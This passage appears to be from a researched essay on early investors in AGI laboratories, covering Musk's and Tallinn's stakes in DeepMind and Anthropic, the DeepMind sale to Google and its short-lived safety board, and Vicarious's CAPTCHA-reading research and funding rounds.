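
### Musk as a public voice

The best argument for the stake is that it helped make Musk one of the first famous people to warn about AI. He began within months of the Google deal, discussing the subject on CNBC in June 2014. *Will the machines take over*, in The Christian Science Monitor, recounts that in August he told his Twitter followers to read *Superintelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about what might happen if machines surpassed people, and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". That October he said that people who develop AI were "summoning the demon", and compared them to a man in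 a story who is sure that his pentagram and holy water will control it. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University, whose advisory board he had joined, published these remarks along with his suggestion that there should be some regulatory oversight, "maybe at the national and international level".

Few politicians were thinking about the dangers of AI in 2014, when Musk began warning about them, and most heard the argument only after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. In May 2015 Musk met privately with President Obama, explained the danger and proposed regulation. Musk told Isaacson that Obama "got it" but that he realised the president was not going to do anything about it.

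It is less clear how much of this Musk owed to his shares. The idea came from the conversation in the canteen, before he invested. Anyone could buy Bostrom's book, and neither the tweet nor the remark about the demon contains anything that only a shareholder could have known. Musk might well have worried just as much if he had not invested.

But the shares probably did help. People who have put money into an idea tend to keep thinking about it, and Musk raised the subject with Page within weeks and kept returning to it for years. His investments also gave reporters a reason to ask him about AI, and gave his answers more weight because he had paid to look inside two AGI laboratories rather than only reading about AI. He began warning the public only after he had lost his stake in DeepMind, and he would have found it awkward to compare AI to nuclear weapons while he was funding it.

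## Jaan Tallinn's one per cent of DeepMind and his seat on its board

Unlike Musk, Tallinn had a seat on DeepMind's board, but he owned very little of the company. People who write about AI risk sometimes name him and Thiel as the men who funded DeepMind, and Tallinn has publicly corrected this. His investment fund did not invest in the first round, the Series A, but it invested in the Series B and C and ended up with about 1 per cent.

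Yudkowsky had introduced the founders to Thiel, but Tallinn met Hassabis on his own. In *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, an April 2023 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Tallinn recalled that he walked up to Hassabis at a conference, and that they began talking and eventually became friends. He thinks they met in about 2011. Of the three investors, Tallinn had thought hardest about the danger before he bought shares. By the time he met Hassabis, he had spent the better part of a year reading Yudkowsky's essays, had questioned him for four hours in a Californian bakery café, and had sent the Singularity Institute a first cheque for $5,000, according to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*.

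Tallinn has not said how much he paid, but he invested some of the money in the troubled Series C, when DeepMind badly needed it. This is awkward because he says he always tried not to speed up the companies he invested in.

### On the board

With 1 per cent of the votes, Tallinn could not have elected himself to the board, so the founders or the larger shareholders must have been content to have him there. He knew the arguments about AI risk well and was probably better able than Musk or Nosek to recognise a worrying result. But the founders could outvote him, so he could only act on what he learned by persuading them.

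Tallinn has said much more about getting onto the board than about what he did there. There doesn't seem to be any public account of him raising a safety matter, questioning a project or losing a vote. Directors normally keep some board business private, and he may have done a good deal that was never made public. It is also unclear how much he had to do with the safety board that the founders asked Google for when they sold the company.

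Tallinn would not have needed to convince Legg or Hassabis that AI was dangerous. He could usefully have added firmer safeguards, such as an outside review of risky experiments or an agreement about when to stop. It is not known whether he tried.

Tallinn told The Cognitive Revolution that other AI companies became easier to get into once he was an investor in DeepMind and then a director. He put money into Vicarious around the same time. By 2023 he had invested in about 180 startups, around half a dozen of which did fundamental AI research. The access was useful to him, but it made the world safer only if he could do something with it.

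In the same interview, Tallinn said that he no longer had much visibility into DeepMind. He had heard that the company was becoming more careful about what it published, but he had not checked whether this was true. Although he had left the board, he was still friends with Hassabis and saw him on about every second trip to London.

### Money that doesn't care

In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023), Tallinn gave his main reason for investing: "I want to displace money that doesn't care." A laboratory raising money will sell its shares to somebody, so each share bought by someone worried about AI is one that an indifferent investor cannot buy.

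The value of investing to monitor a company, the reason Musk gave, depends on what the investor learns. Displacement, which means keeping another investor out, could do some good even if the investor never read a report. Seeking control takes a large stake or a veto, but even a tiny holding does a tiny amount of good through displacement.

Tallinn's investment might help partly by leaving the founders with one fewer shareholder pressing them for quick profits. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he pitched himself to founders as someone who invested his own money and had no boss. A venture capitalist answers to the people whose money he manages, but Tallinn could give up a profit if that did more good, and he would not push uneasy founders into, say, a defence contract. He said founders usually liked this.

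Tallinn has roughly described his policy as "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety", and he noted that Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder and philanthropist, and the Future of Life Institute had done much the same. If Google paid about £400 million for DeepMind, as newspapers reported, a 1 per cent stake was worth about £4 million. By 2018, according to Popular Science, Tallinn had given MIRI more than $600,000 and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute more than $310,000, and had put close to $200,000 into starting CSER. The DeepMind stake would have paid for all three several times over, but he was already rich from Skype and might have made the same gifts without it.

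In a 2024 interview on Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, Tallinn said that he invested to have a voice and to displace people who did not care. He said his main constraint was not to accelerate the companies, so he was "always like a small investor".

Both the benefit and the limit depend on who else would have invested. Suppose a laboratory wants $10 million and indifferent investors would provide all of it. If a worried investor puts in $1 million, the laboratory still gets $10 million, and the indifferent investors own a little less of it. But if the indifferent investors have only $9 million, the worried investor's $1 million displaces nobody and gives the laboratory 11 per cent more to spend. A small stake does little good in the first case and little harm in the second. Tallinn's 1 per cent left the other 99 per cent of DeepMind with whoever would have owned it anyway.

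Tallinn mentions having a voice nearly every time he explains why he invested. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he bought into fundamental research companies for influence, not money, and that he wanted "just enough to have a voice". A voice is less than control, and its value depends on whether the founders listen and are free to act on the advice.

### "Plan A failed"

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Tallinn helped draft it, but Anthropic and the other laboratories he had funded did not sign it. "Plan A failed", he told Semafor that April, describing a "dissonance" between people's private concern and their public efforts to avoid any step that would address it. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told Semafor that the company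 had a policy of not signing petitions.

Tallinn was more precise on The Cognitive Revolution, where he said that laboratory leaders talked sensibly, both in public and with one another, about the need to coordinate and be careful, but never said when. The letter was meant to suggest that they do it now.

A refusal to sign one letter is limited evidence about whether more than ten years of investing worked. Having shareholders like Tallinn might have made the laboratories more careful in other ways. He thought the world was lucky that the leading laboratories at least did not dismiss the danger, and he told Semafor that Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, to work on safety first.

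He didn't think this was nearly enough. He put the chance that a new generation of models would end all life at between 1 and 50 per cent, taking a generation to mean a tenfold increase in the computing used for training. For a single figure he used the geometric mean, about 7 per cent. He had spent time in both Anthropic's and DeepMind's offices, and said Anthropic's had a much stronger safety culture. But for anyone who accepts his estimate, a laboratory's culture matters far less than the decision to train the model at all, and his shares had not changed that decision.

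DeepMind shows the problem most clearly, because its founders agreed with Tallinn from the start. In April 2023 he was sympathetic to Hassabis, who was running a subsidiary of Google and had to satisfy many conflicting demands. In Manifold's *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk*, an interview recorded in late April 2026, Tallinn said Hassabis had hoped to build a comfortable lead over everyone else, stop at some point, and use the lead to make AI safer. The plan failed when OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI appeared, since people and ideas moved between the companies and none of them was ever far ahead. Any laboratory that slowed down alone would drop out of the race.

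If this is right, a worried shareholder can achieve very little by persuading one founder, because the founder is constrained too. Tallinn has changed his approach accordingly. In 2023 he wanted governments to cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model. In 2024 he said he was moving from funding safety research to more direct action, partly because advances in safety were quickly being used to make AI more capable. By 2026 he had found that talking to legislators achieved little under the current US administration, and was trying to build public demand for rules so that politicians would have a reason to make them.

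Tallinn was still investing as of 2024. A full-time team made most of the decisions, but he said he still took opportunities that he thought would make a company safer.

### Anthropic, 2021

In his account of Hassabis's plan, Tallinn leaves out his own part in its failure. He had led the first large funding round for Anthropic, one of the new laboratories that made a comfortable lead impossible.

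Asked at Effective Altruism Global in 2018 whether he supported businesses or charities, Tallinn said almost entirely charities, because an organisation that aims both to do good and to make a profit must trade one off against the other. During the pandemic, he heard that Dario Amodei was leaving OpenAI to start a company, and he got in touch at once. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that Amodei and his colleagues left partly because they thought OpenAI was not focused enough on safety. In 2021 Tallinn led the $124 million Series A of their new company, Anthropic.

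Tallinn had mixed feelings about Anthropic. He told Semafor that it was great to have a company focused on safety, but "on the other hand, this is proliferation", since one more competitor might make everybody go faster. He had faced the same dilemma at DeepMind, on a much smaller scale. His claim in 2024 that he was always a small investor is hard to reconcile with leading a round of this size, even if his percentage was modest. By April 2023 Google had invested $300 million in Anthropic, more than twice the whole Series A.

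Tallinn had been a director of DeepMind, but he chose not to take a board seat at Anthropic. In the 2026 Manifold interview, he said he saw a conflict of interest that would have interfered with his work with the Future of Life Institute. He argued instead for Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of MIRI who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, because he wanted somebody on the board who would represent his worries.

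The conflict was real, because the institute would later call on companies like Anthropic to stop their most important work. During his time at DeepMind, Tallinn's main public project had been CSER, a university research centre that was not asking anyone to pause, so he could more easily combine it with a board seat. His choice in 2021 suggests that he had come to value the freedom to campaign more than a director's vote, though it meant that somebody else had to speak for him in the boardroom.

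Tallinn kept a lesser role at Anthropic as a board observer, who can normally attend meetings but not vote. In 2026 he said that the company's board had grown until each stakeholder had "less and less voice", and that events moved too fast to follow easily from outside the Bay Area. That spring Anthropic had held back the general release of its most capable model, Claude Mythos. Tallinn called this the first serious counterexample to his belief that companies would not restrain themselves, but told Hsu that he had not played a direct part in it. In 2024 he had not tried to tell Amodei to stop, because it "wouldn't work". "I don't think I can make them", he said in 2026 of companies that do not want to do something. His formal position at DeepMind had been stronger, but he had still depended on founders who could outvote him.

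### What an investment signals

Tallinn's investments also raise a problem regardless of how much he learned or influenced. In an online exchange some years after the Anthropic deal, a critic told him that people could reasonably take an investment in an AI company as an endorsement of its existence, and that investing could make someone less willing to criticise the company later. The critic suggested that he publish his concerns before investing, so that engineers considering jobs there would know what to watch for and executives would have specific concerns to answer.

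An investor who buys shares for profit gives little evidence that a company is safe. Tallinn is a donor known for fearing AI, so he seems to have checked whether DeepMind was safe before investing, which may reassure a talented engineer with doubts.

Tallinn agreed with the critic. He said that another potential investor had stayed out of Anthropic largely to avoid signalling approval, and that the same worry had made him hesitate. He had discussed it in a call with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, then the head of MIRI. But when he imagined a world in which he had declined, it did not seem obviously better to him, though he allowed that a difference might still emerge. That comparison does not address the worry about signalling approval. Anthropic would probably have found the money elsewhere and might well have existed either way, but only Tallinn's participation could signal his approval. He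 did not take up the suggestion that he publish his concerns first, which would have weakened that signal with little downside.

There is less evidence that Tallinn's shares kept him quiet. He co-founded the institute that called for the pause, told Hsu in 2024 that experiments at the frontier were "completely reckless", and said of Anthropic's work that he was not sure "if anyone should be" doing it. He was more guarded about specifics. In April 2023 The Cognitive Revolution asked him about a leaked document in which Anthropic reportedly planned to raise about $5 billion for much larger models. He said he could not comment on its accuracy because he was an investor and a board observer, but that if the report was accurate, it was strong evidence of a race between American companies "that is going to get us killed".

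## The sale of DeepMind to Google and the safety board that followed

Hassabis had always told his employees that DeepMind would stay independent. According to Metz and colleagues, he believed this was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous, but he changed his mind when large companies began paying tens of millions of dollars for a few researchers. In January 2014 he sold DeepMind to Google. The sale decided who would control the laboratory's work, so this was when its worried shareholders had the most reason to use their influence.

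### Google and Facebook

Musk may have helped to interest Google in DeepMind. In 2012, a few weeks after Hassabis warned him about AI, Musk described the company to Larry Page, Google's chief executive and an old friend. *Book review* calls this bragging about his investment and says it possibly helped prompt Google to buy. The timing is consistent with this, since MrWeb, citing Forbes, reported that Google had already tried and failed to buy DeepMind in 2012. If Musk's conversation with Page did start Google's interest, a shareholder who wanted to keep an eye on AI helped a leading laboratory become part of the company he later least wanted to have it.

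Google would probably have noticed DeepMind without Musk. It won the 2012 auction for Hinton and his two students, in which DeepMind bid but dropped out early. Hinton, who owned a few DeepMind shares, then went to work for Google. Page also saw a demonstration of the Atari-playing program and could judge for himself that it was impressive. Musk may have led Google to DeepMind some months sooner, but it is hard to believe that a company that spent $44 million on three researchers would have overlooked a whole laboratory.

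Page approached Hassabis directly in June 2013. Hassabis was unenthusiastic about joining Google, but he disliked raising money, and Founders Fund's retreat from the Series C that year made it much worse. Page could offer him as much computing power as the research needed and an end to pitching. According to Pulse, DeepMind grew under Google from fewer than 100 people to more than 500 within a few years, and in 2015 it spent £44.3 million (about $68 million) on payroll and related costs. That was slightly more than the whole Series C that Hassabis had hoped to raise.

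Facebook also tried to buy DeepMind. Mark Zuckerberg offered the founders a bigger payout than Google did, but he would not agree to their conditions on how Facebook could use the technology. *Book review* gives another reason the deal failed: Hassabis didn't think Zuckerberg saw that AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Both reasons may be true, since a buyer who regards AI as one promising technology among several is unlikely to see why it needs an ethics board. Google and Facebook both wanted DeepMind to move to Silicon Valley, as Thiel once had, but the founders again managed to stay in London.

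The founders gave up money by choosing Google over Facebook. It is less clear whether the investors did, because a bidder can pay founders extra, for example to stay on, without paying more for each share. If Facebook also offered more per share, the investors had a financial reason to press for its bid, but nobody reports that they did. Not pressing for it may be the most useful thing they did for safety during the sale, though they were about to make several times their money from Google and had little reason to object.

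### Musk's bid

When Musk heard at the end of 2013 that Google planned to buy DeepMind, he tried to buy it himself. According to Isaacson, Musk and Nosek were at a party in Los Angeles when they went to an upstairs closet and spoke to Hassabis on Skype for an hour. "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry," Musk told him. Musk and Page also argued about whether machines might replace people, and Page called Musk a "specieist", meaning someone who unfairly favours his own species. Isaacson places that argument at Musk's birthday party in 2013, which would help explain the bid, but Metz and colleagues place it at his party in July 2015, long after the sale.

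Hassabis turned Musk down. *Book review* concludes that he did so mainly because Google could credibly promise computing power and Musk could not. Musk's ability to raise the money also looked doubtful without Thiel's support. Nosek, a partner at Thiel's firm, was personally helping Musk, but the firm did not fund the bid.

Musk would have needed far more than the purchase price, because an independent DeepMind would have had no revenue and needed tens of millions of dollars a year for salaries alone. The review points out that OpenAI and Anthropic later showed that an independent laboratory could raise enough money, though with difficulty. But they did so when investors were far more excited about AI, and OpenAI still turned to Microsoft for $1 billion within four years of its founding. Hassabis had nearly missed payroll in 2013, so he had good reason to doubt that private backers would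 keep funding the company.

It is also unclear whether DeepMind would have been safer with Musk. Mallaby writes that Musk tried to buy the company "allegedly to safeguard it for humanity". In late 2017, according to Metz and colleagues, Musk planned to take control of OpenAI, make it commercial and join it to Tesla. His own AI company now belongs to a conglomerate worth more than a trillion dollars. In 2013 Hassabis was choosing between two very rich men who would each have owned the laboratory outright, though Page, unlike Musk, had the computers.

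### The price and the shareholders

Google confirmed the purchase in late January 2014 but refused to disclose the price, and news reports of it varied widely. MCV's *Theme Park lead programmer sells AI start-up to Google for $400m* took its figure from the technology site Re/code, while Dawn's *Google buys artificial intelligence startup in UK* (2014) put the price at $500 million. City AM's *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal* was much closer to later figures, since £400 million was about $660 million at the exchange rate MCV used. By October, Robohub's *Google adds to DeepMind, acquiring 2 UK startups* (2014) gave $643 million, and Metz and colleagues gave $650 million.

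City AM also called Founders Fund and Musk's trust "small investors". That was true of Musk's trust, but Founders Fund owned more of DeepMind than anyone else. British companies must file a yearly list of shareholders with Companies House, the official register. Companies House's *Annual Return* (2014) includes the shareholders who sold to Google. The table gives the larger holders and a few others, with what each would have received if Google paid $650 million, divided equally among the shares.

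| Holder | Shares | Percentage | Part of $650 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund | 4,490,487 | 27.4% | $178 million |
| Demis Hassabis | 3,435,605 | 20.9% | $136 million |
| Deakin Enterprises | 1,223,421 | 7.5% | $48 million |
| Mustafa Suleyman | 867,672 | 5.3% | $34 million |
| Shane Legg | 736,406 | 4.5% | $29 million |
| Elon Musk's trust | 505,051 | 3.1% | $20 million |
| Duke Endowment | 90,267 | 0.6% | $3.6 million |
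| Geoffrey Hinton | 13,126 | 0.1% | $0.5 million |
| Everyone else | 5,044,323 | 30.7% | $200 million |
| Total | 16,406,358 | 100% | $650 million |

Tallinn held about 1 per cent, worth roughly $6.5 million. Pulse's headline, that Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders, is true only if each founder is counted separately. Together the three held 5,039,683 shares, or 30.7 per cent, which was more than the fund held.

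The payouts are estimates, because Google may have paid part of the price later, or only to people who stayed, and staff may have held options (rights to buy shares cheaply) that the register leaves out. Investors may also have had the right to get their money back first. If they had taken back $50 million and all shareholders had then split the remaining $600 million in proportion to their shares, Hassabis would have received about $126 million. Mallaby gives his payout as $136 million, which matches a proportional split of the full price. That supports the table, unless Mallaby made the same calculation from the same register. At the lowest reported price, $400 million, Founders Fund would have received about $109 million.

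The register also supports Isaacson's figure of $5 million for Musk's investment. Musk's 505,051 shares are the number that $5 million buys at $9.90 each. That is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the figure is very probably right. Companies House's *Annual Return* (2012) lists 10,582,346 DeepMind shares in September 2012, worth about $105 million at that price. So Musk probably never owned as much as 5 per cent of the company, and later rounds cut his stake to 3.1 per cent. Within two years of his investment, Google paid about $39.60 a share, four times his price.

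Deakin Enterprises was the largest outside shareholder after Founders Fund. Its name doesn't show who was behind it, but it may have belonged to Solina Chau's backers. This is a guess based on the share price. If her reported $13.6 million bought all of Deakin's shares, they cost about $11 each, a little more than Musk paid, which is plausible for a round a year or so later. The Duke Endowment, an American charitable foundation, is not known for worrying about AI.

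### Whether the investors could have stopped the sale

Founders Fund owned nearly half of DeepMind at the end of 2010. Companies House's *Annual Return* (2011) put the company's total at 6,383,752 shares in September 2011, half of which is about 3.2 million. The fund finished with almost 4.5 million, so it must have bought at least 1.3 million more in later rounds, regardless of what it refused to buy in the Series C. Those extra shares kept its stake above the 25 per cent it needed to block a major change, when it would otherwise have fallen to 19.5 per cent or less.

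The fund could probably have used this power in the last weeks before the sale. Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)* lists new shares issued on 2 December 2013, a change to the rights attached to shares later that month, and further shareholder resolutions in January. A determined owner of 27 per cent could have obstructed changes of this kind. Its power over the sale itself depended on the drag-along clause, which is private, but the founders held less than a third of the shares and could hardly have forced the deal on their largest shareholder. Founders Fund and Musk together held 30.5 per cent, almost exactly as much as the three founders.

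No one reports that the fund objected to the sale. It had been nervous about DeepMind's lack of revenue, and Google was offering it about $178 million. A venture fund has a duty to its backers, and turning down that sum to keep AGI out of Google's hands would have been very hard to explain to them. Musk did object, but he could not have blocked the sale with his 3.1 per cent stake.

DeepMind's spokesperson claimed that the founders had a permanent majority on the board, but the accounts that DeepMind (2015) filed for 2014 list six directors who resigned on the day of the sale, and only three were founders. The other three were Nosek, Tallinn and a director named Swanson, so the founders held only half the seats. They may have had extra votes or the chairman's casting vote, or the spokesperson may have counted Swanson as an ally. All three outside directors would have had to oppose the founders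 together to hold up a decision. Nosek was helping the rival bidder, and Tallinn has not said how he saw the sale.

All six directors resigned on 24 January 2014, and Google's appointees replaced them. According to Companies House, DeepMind issued a last batch of new shares the same day. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman continued to run the laboratory, but as managers of a company Google owned, and they no longer sat on its legal board. Anything they wanted from Google after the sale therefore had to be in the contract.

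### Who won the conditions

Google promised the founders that it would not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists would oversee any AGI that came from it. According to Metz and colleagues, Hassabis and his co-founders insisted on both promises. According to *Book review*, Suleyman was the founder who most wanted an ethics and safety board.

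DeepMind's leaders were in a strong position to insist on conditions for the sale. Google was paying more for the team of about fifty people than for any product, and the laboratory would have been worth little if they had left. They also had a higher offer from another bidder. Investors had no such leverage because they could only threaten to sell their shares.

The names of DeepMind's billionaire investors were of some use in Suleyman's bluff, though he has said that the investors "didn't really have our backs". A buyer who believes that Thiel, Musk and Li Ka-shing will keep funding the company has to offer better terms than one who knows it nearly missed payroll. This is probably the most the investors contributed to the conditions, and they did so without knowing or intending it. The bluff depended on Google not finding out how the Series C had gone.

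Musk has a better claim than the other investors to credit for the safety board. In Isaacson's account, Page agreed after the deal to set up a safety council with Musk as a member, which suggests that Google was trying to placate him after he had fought the sale. Musk's protests may well have got him his seat, but they can't have been the origin of the idea, because DeepMind's founders had also demanded a safety board in their talks with Facebook, which were unrelated to Page's promise.

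Tallinn's influence on the ethics board is harder to judge. He was a director until the day of the sale, he cared about AI risk more than any other investor did, and he was a friend of Hassabis. He would probably have supported an ethics board and may have suggested features of it. But the founders were worried about AGI before they met him, and neither he nor they have said the board was his idea.

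The conditions were unusual for the time and the founders deserve credit for them, but both conditions were weak. The founders were best placed to enforce them, and they now worked for Google. The contract is private, so outsiders don't know what the board was entitled to see, whether it could overrule Google, or what would count as AGI. An owner can ignore the advice of a board whose members serve at its invitation, even if the board is called "independent".

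### The meeting at SpaceX

The board first met on 14 August 2015, almost nineteen months after the sale. According to Metz and colleagues, it met in a conference room next to Musk's office at SpaceX, with a window onto the rocket factory. Hassabis had visited the same factory in 2012 to win Musk over, but Musk now had no shares in DeepMind and no control over it. Isaacson lists Page, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt and LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman among those present. Metz and colleagues add that Musk and Page had stopped speaking soon after the party in July.

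The board did not meet again. Sam Teller, then Musk's chief of staff, told Isaacson that Musk came away from the meeting thinking the board was "basically bullshit", apparently meaning that Google did not intend to let it restrain anything. Musk may have been right, but one meeting is thin evidence, and by then he had another reason to be dissatisfied. Within months he and Hoffman were backing OpenAI, a laboratory set up to compete with Google. Sam Altman, its other main founder, had written to Musk in May about starting such a laboratory, according to emails that later came out in Musk's lawsuit, and the two had dinner with several AI researchers that summer.

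Hassabis took this as a betrayal. Mallaby writes that he had invited Musk and Hoffman in good faith, and that they had listened to DeepMind's plans and then "used what they had heard to double-cross him". Mallaby is describing Hassabis's anger here, and it isn't clear how much Musk and Hoffman learned at the meeting. Musk already believed that DeepMind was far ahead and that Google should not control AGI, and he could have started a rival without hearing DeepMind's plans. The meeting may only have confirmed to him that he could not influence DeepMind from the inside.

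Still, it is easy to see why Google and DeepMind did not call a second meeting. An overseer needs to know a laboratory's plans, which a competitor would also like to know. The people best able to judge DeepMind's work also had the expertise, money or contacts to start something similar, and the founders had apparently not protected themselves against this. They could have filled the board with academics and former officials, or made members promise to stay out of AI companies for some years. Such a board would have been safer to confide in, though perhaps easier for Google to ignore.

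Investors who say they want to watch an AI company are open to the same suspicion. Musk was worried about DeepMind and spent three years getting closer to it, first as a shareholder and then as a member of its safety board, but he ended up funding its main competitor. A founder who knows this will be more careful about sharing research plans with a billionaire who fears AI.

### The founders' attempt to leave

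With the board gone, DeepMind's founders spent several years asking Google for a structure that would put their most sensitive research outside the company's ordinary control. *Book review* mentions considerable tension around 2017 between Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, who had become Google's chief executive in 2015, and describes Pichai as rather short-sighted about how far AI might go. Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin understood the technology better, but they were no longer active enough in the company to settle the matter. Hassabis had sold largely because of his understanding with Page, and he now had to negotiate with Page's successor.

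The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that the talks had failed. The founders had proposed, among other things, a legal structure like those non-profit groups use, arguing that a single company should not control very powerful AI. Google had rejected the proposal, and DeepMind's leaders had told their staff about the decision that spring. Google had funded the laboratory for seven years and owned all of it, so the founders could bargain only by threatening to resign.

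The ban on military use formally lasted longer, but it also depends on Google. In February 2025, the company removed from its published AI principles a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Those principles were separate from the sale contract, whose terms remain private, so it is unclear whether the original promise to DeepMind is still binding.

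## Vicarious, the AGI company that turned to warehouse robots

Eight weeks after Google bought DeepMind, newspapers reported that Musk had invested in Vicarious, a Californian company also trying to build AGI. Scott Phoenix and Dileep George had founded it in 2010. According to Good Ventures (2012), an investment firm that led one of Vicarious's funding rounds, Phoenix had earlier been an entrepreneur in residence at Founders Fund, a title venture firms give to founders who are deciding what company to start next. George had co-founded Numenta, which like Vicarious took its ideas from the brain, with Jeff Hawkins and Donna Dubinsky, who were behind the Palm handheld computers.

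Phoenix had a fairly exact definition of AGI. He told High (2016), in *Vicarious Is The AI Company That Includes Zuckerberg, Bezos, Musk, And Thiel*, that he wanted a program that would learn the same concepts and abilities as a person, given the same experiences from birth to adulthood. People learn many things from a few examples, so a company with this goal had to find out how.

### How the program read distorted letters

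Most AI researchers in the 2010s were turning to deep learning, in which a large network with little built-in structure learns from a huge number of examples. George thought the brain needed far fewer examples because evolution had built assumptions about the world into it. "Your brain is not an unstructured neural network," he said in Axios' *Computers are learning to recognize letters like we do*. So he and his colleagues built similar assumptions into a program they called the Recursive Cortical Network, after the cortex, the outer layer of the brain.

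The program stores a description of each letter and reads by working out which letters could have produced the image. In WGBH's *AI model fundamentally cracks CAPTCHAs, scientists say* (2017), George explained that it learns a letter's contours separately from its interior and the background. *A detailed theory of thalamic and cortical microcircuits for predictive visual inference*, a later paper on the same network, uses the example of a square made of corners, each made of short line segments. Any part can move, turn or change size a little, so the program can recognise a slanted letter after seeing only an upright one. Links between neighbouring parts allow only movements that fit together, so an outline can bend without breaking.

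To read a word, the program looks for the letters, positions and distortions that best account for the edges in the image. Parts of the network exchange estimates until they converge on an answer. Since each letter has to account for particular edges, the program can separate overlapping letters while it recognises them, without first cutting up the word.

Vicarious tried this on CAPTCHAs, the distorted words that websites ask visitors to type to prove they are human. It announced in 2013 that it could solve them, and Entrepreneur's *The Robots Are Coming* put its success rate at 90 per cent on CAPTCHAs from Google, Yahoo and PayPal. George's team published lower rates in the journal Science in October 2017: 66.6 per cent on Google's reCAPTCHA, 64.4 per cent on BotDetect, 57.4 per cent on Yahoo and 57.1 per cent on PayPal. According to Live Science's *Robot Cracks Those Curvy Captchas in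 Minutes*, adapting the program to a single style could raise the rate to 90 per cent, which may be what the company meant in 2013.

Even the lower rates were easily good enough. Researchers consider a CAPTCHA broken if a program can solve 1 per cent of them, because a bot can keep trying. A bot that solves 66.6 per cent needs only one or two attempts, compared with about 100 at 1 per cent. A program has to get every letter right, so one that reads each letter with 95 per cent accuracy would solve only 66 per cent of eight-letter puzzles (0.95⁸).

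The program needed little training, learning to solve reCAPTCHA from about five clean examples of each character. The researchers also trained a deep-learning network, which solved 89.9 per cent of the puzzles but needed 2.3 million images. Its accuracy fell sharply when they spaced the letters slightly further apart. The Science paper, *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency*, claims that the program beat deep networks at reading text in photographs with 300 times less data. Brenden Lake, a New York University researcher who was not involved, told Axios that it was "definitely grasping some important structure" in the letters.

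A year later Yousef, Hussain and Mohammed (2018), in *Accurate, Data-Efficient, Unconstrained Text Recognition with Convolutional Neural Networks*, beat Vicarious by more than 20 percentage points on Vicarious's own reCAPTCHA data. They used a convolutional network, the standard deep-learning design for images, trained on labelled lines and words. This does not refute George's claim about learning from a few clean letters, but anyone with plenty of labelled examples now had little reason to use his more complicated method. In most of AI, such examples were becoming easier to collect.

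### Five rounds and three totals

Founders Fund led Vicarious's first institutional round, and Dustin Moskovitz took part, according to The Next Web's *AI-focused Vicarious lands $15m from Dustin Moskovitz, others* (2012). Vicarious launched in February 2011 with money from Founders Fund, Moskovitz, the venture firm Felicis, former Facebook chief technology officer Adam D'Angelo, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir.

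Good Ventures led the $15 million Series A in August 2012. Moskovitz had set up the firm to invest and give all its earnings to a foundation run by his fiancée, Cari Tuna. Founders Fund invested again, alongside Open Field Capital, Steve Brown and Zarco Investment Group. Zarco's managing partner, Patri Friedman, was chairman of the Seasteading Institute, which promotes cities at sea and had been one of the eight causes at Thiel's philanthropy evening in 2010.

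Vicarious raised $40 million in its next round, in March 2014, led by the venture firm Formation 8, according to VCPost's *Mark Zuckerberg and Ashton Kutcher invest $40M in stealthy AI startup Vicarious* (2014). The actor Ashton Kutcher invested through his own fund, and The Register's *Zuckerberg, Musk and Fake Steve Jobs invest in secretive AI firm* (2014) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Musk had invested too. Phoenix would not confirm this to Entrepreneur, but Musk confirmed it on CNBC that June. In November ABB, a Swiss maker of industrial robots, added $12 million, and Tobe (2014), in *ABB invests in AI startup Vicarious*, listed Amazon's Jeff Bezos and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla as existing backers. Khosla's firm then led a $50 million Series C in July 2017.

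Published totals for Vicarious's funding range from $122 million to $263 million. The lower figure, from Axios' *A stealthy startup says it's building A.I. for robots*, is the sum of the announced rounds listed in Wellfound's *Vicarious AI Funding*. The higher figure is from Forge's *Vicarious stock*, a page on a marketplace for private companies' shares.

| Round | Announced | Forge's figure |
|---|---|---|
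| First round, 2011 | $5 million | Not listed |
| Series A, August 2012 | $15 million | $35.0 million |
| Series B, March 2014 | $40 million | $51.0 million |
| ABB, November 2014 | $12 million | Not listed |
| Series C, July 2017 | $50 million | $176.6 million |
| Total | $122 million | $262.6 million |

Most of the difference is in the Series C. Vicarious probably kept selling shares on the same terms after the announcement and raised about $127 million more. Adding this to $122 million gives $249 million, close to the "over $250M" on Vicarious's website. Forge's Series B figure is nearly the sum of the March 2014 round and ABB's $12 million. Forge's Series A figure is harder to explain, since it exceeds the first two rounds together by $15 million. Forge's amounts match the number of shares times the price, so Forge may be counting early loans that turned into shares at a discount. Phoenix's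 own figure, about $130 million "that we've announced", probably dates from soon after the 2017 round and includes some smaller sums.

Forge values Vicarious at about $273 million after the 2014 round, so the $40 million bought roughly 15 per cent of the company. Musk, as one of several investors, probably got a few per cent. Forge also lists Thiel as an investor in that round. If the list is right, he invested in an AGI company with no product, at more than twice the valuation Musk had accepted at DeepMind, only months after Founders Fund had backed out of its promise there. Thiel may have had more faith in Vicarious, or the money from Google may have changed his mind, but it seems less likely that he had simply lost interest in expensive AI companies.

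### Which of the investors worried about AI

Thiel and Tallinn were already AI-risk donors when they invested in Vicarious, and Musk became one ten months after the 2014 round. Moskovitz later became a major funder of AI-safety work. Zuckerberg, Bezos, Khosla, Kutcher, ABB and the other corporate investors do not appear to have funded work on AI risk then or since. Khosla's firm and ABB are the main named investors in the Series C, which makes up two thirds of Forge's total, so most of the money probably came from investors with no special interest in AI risk.

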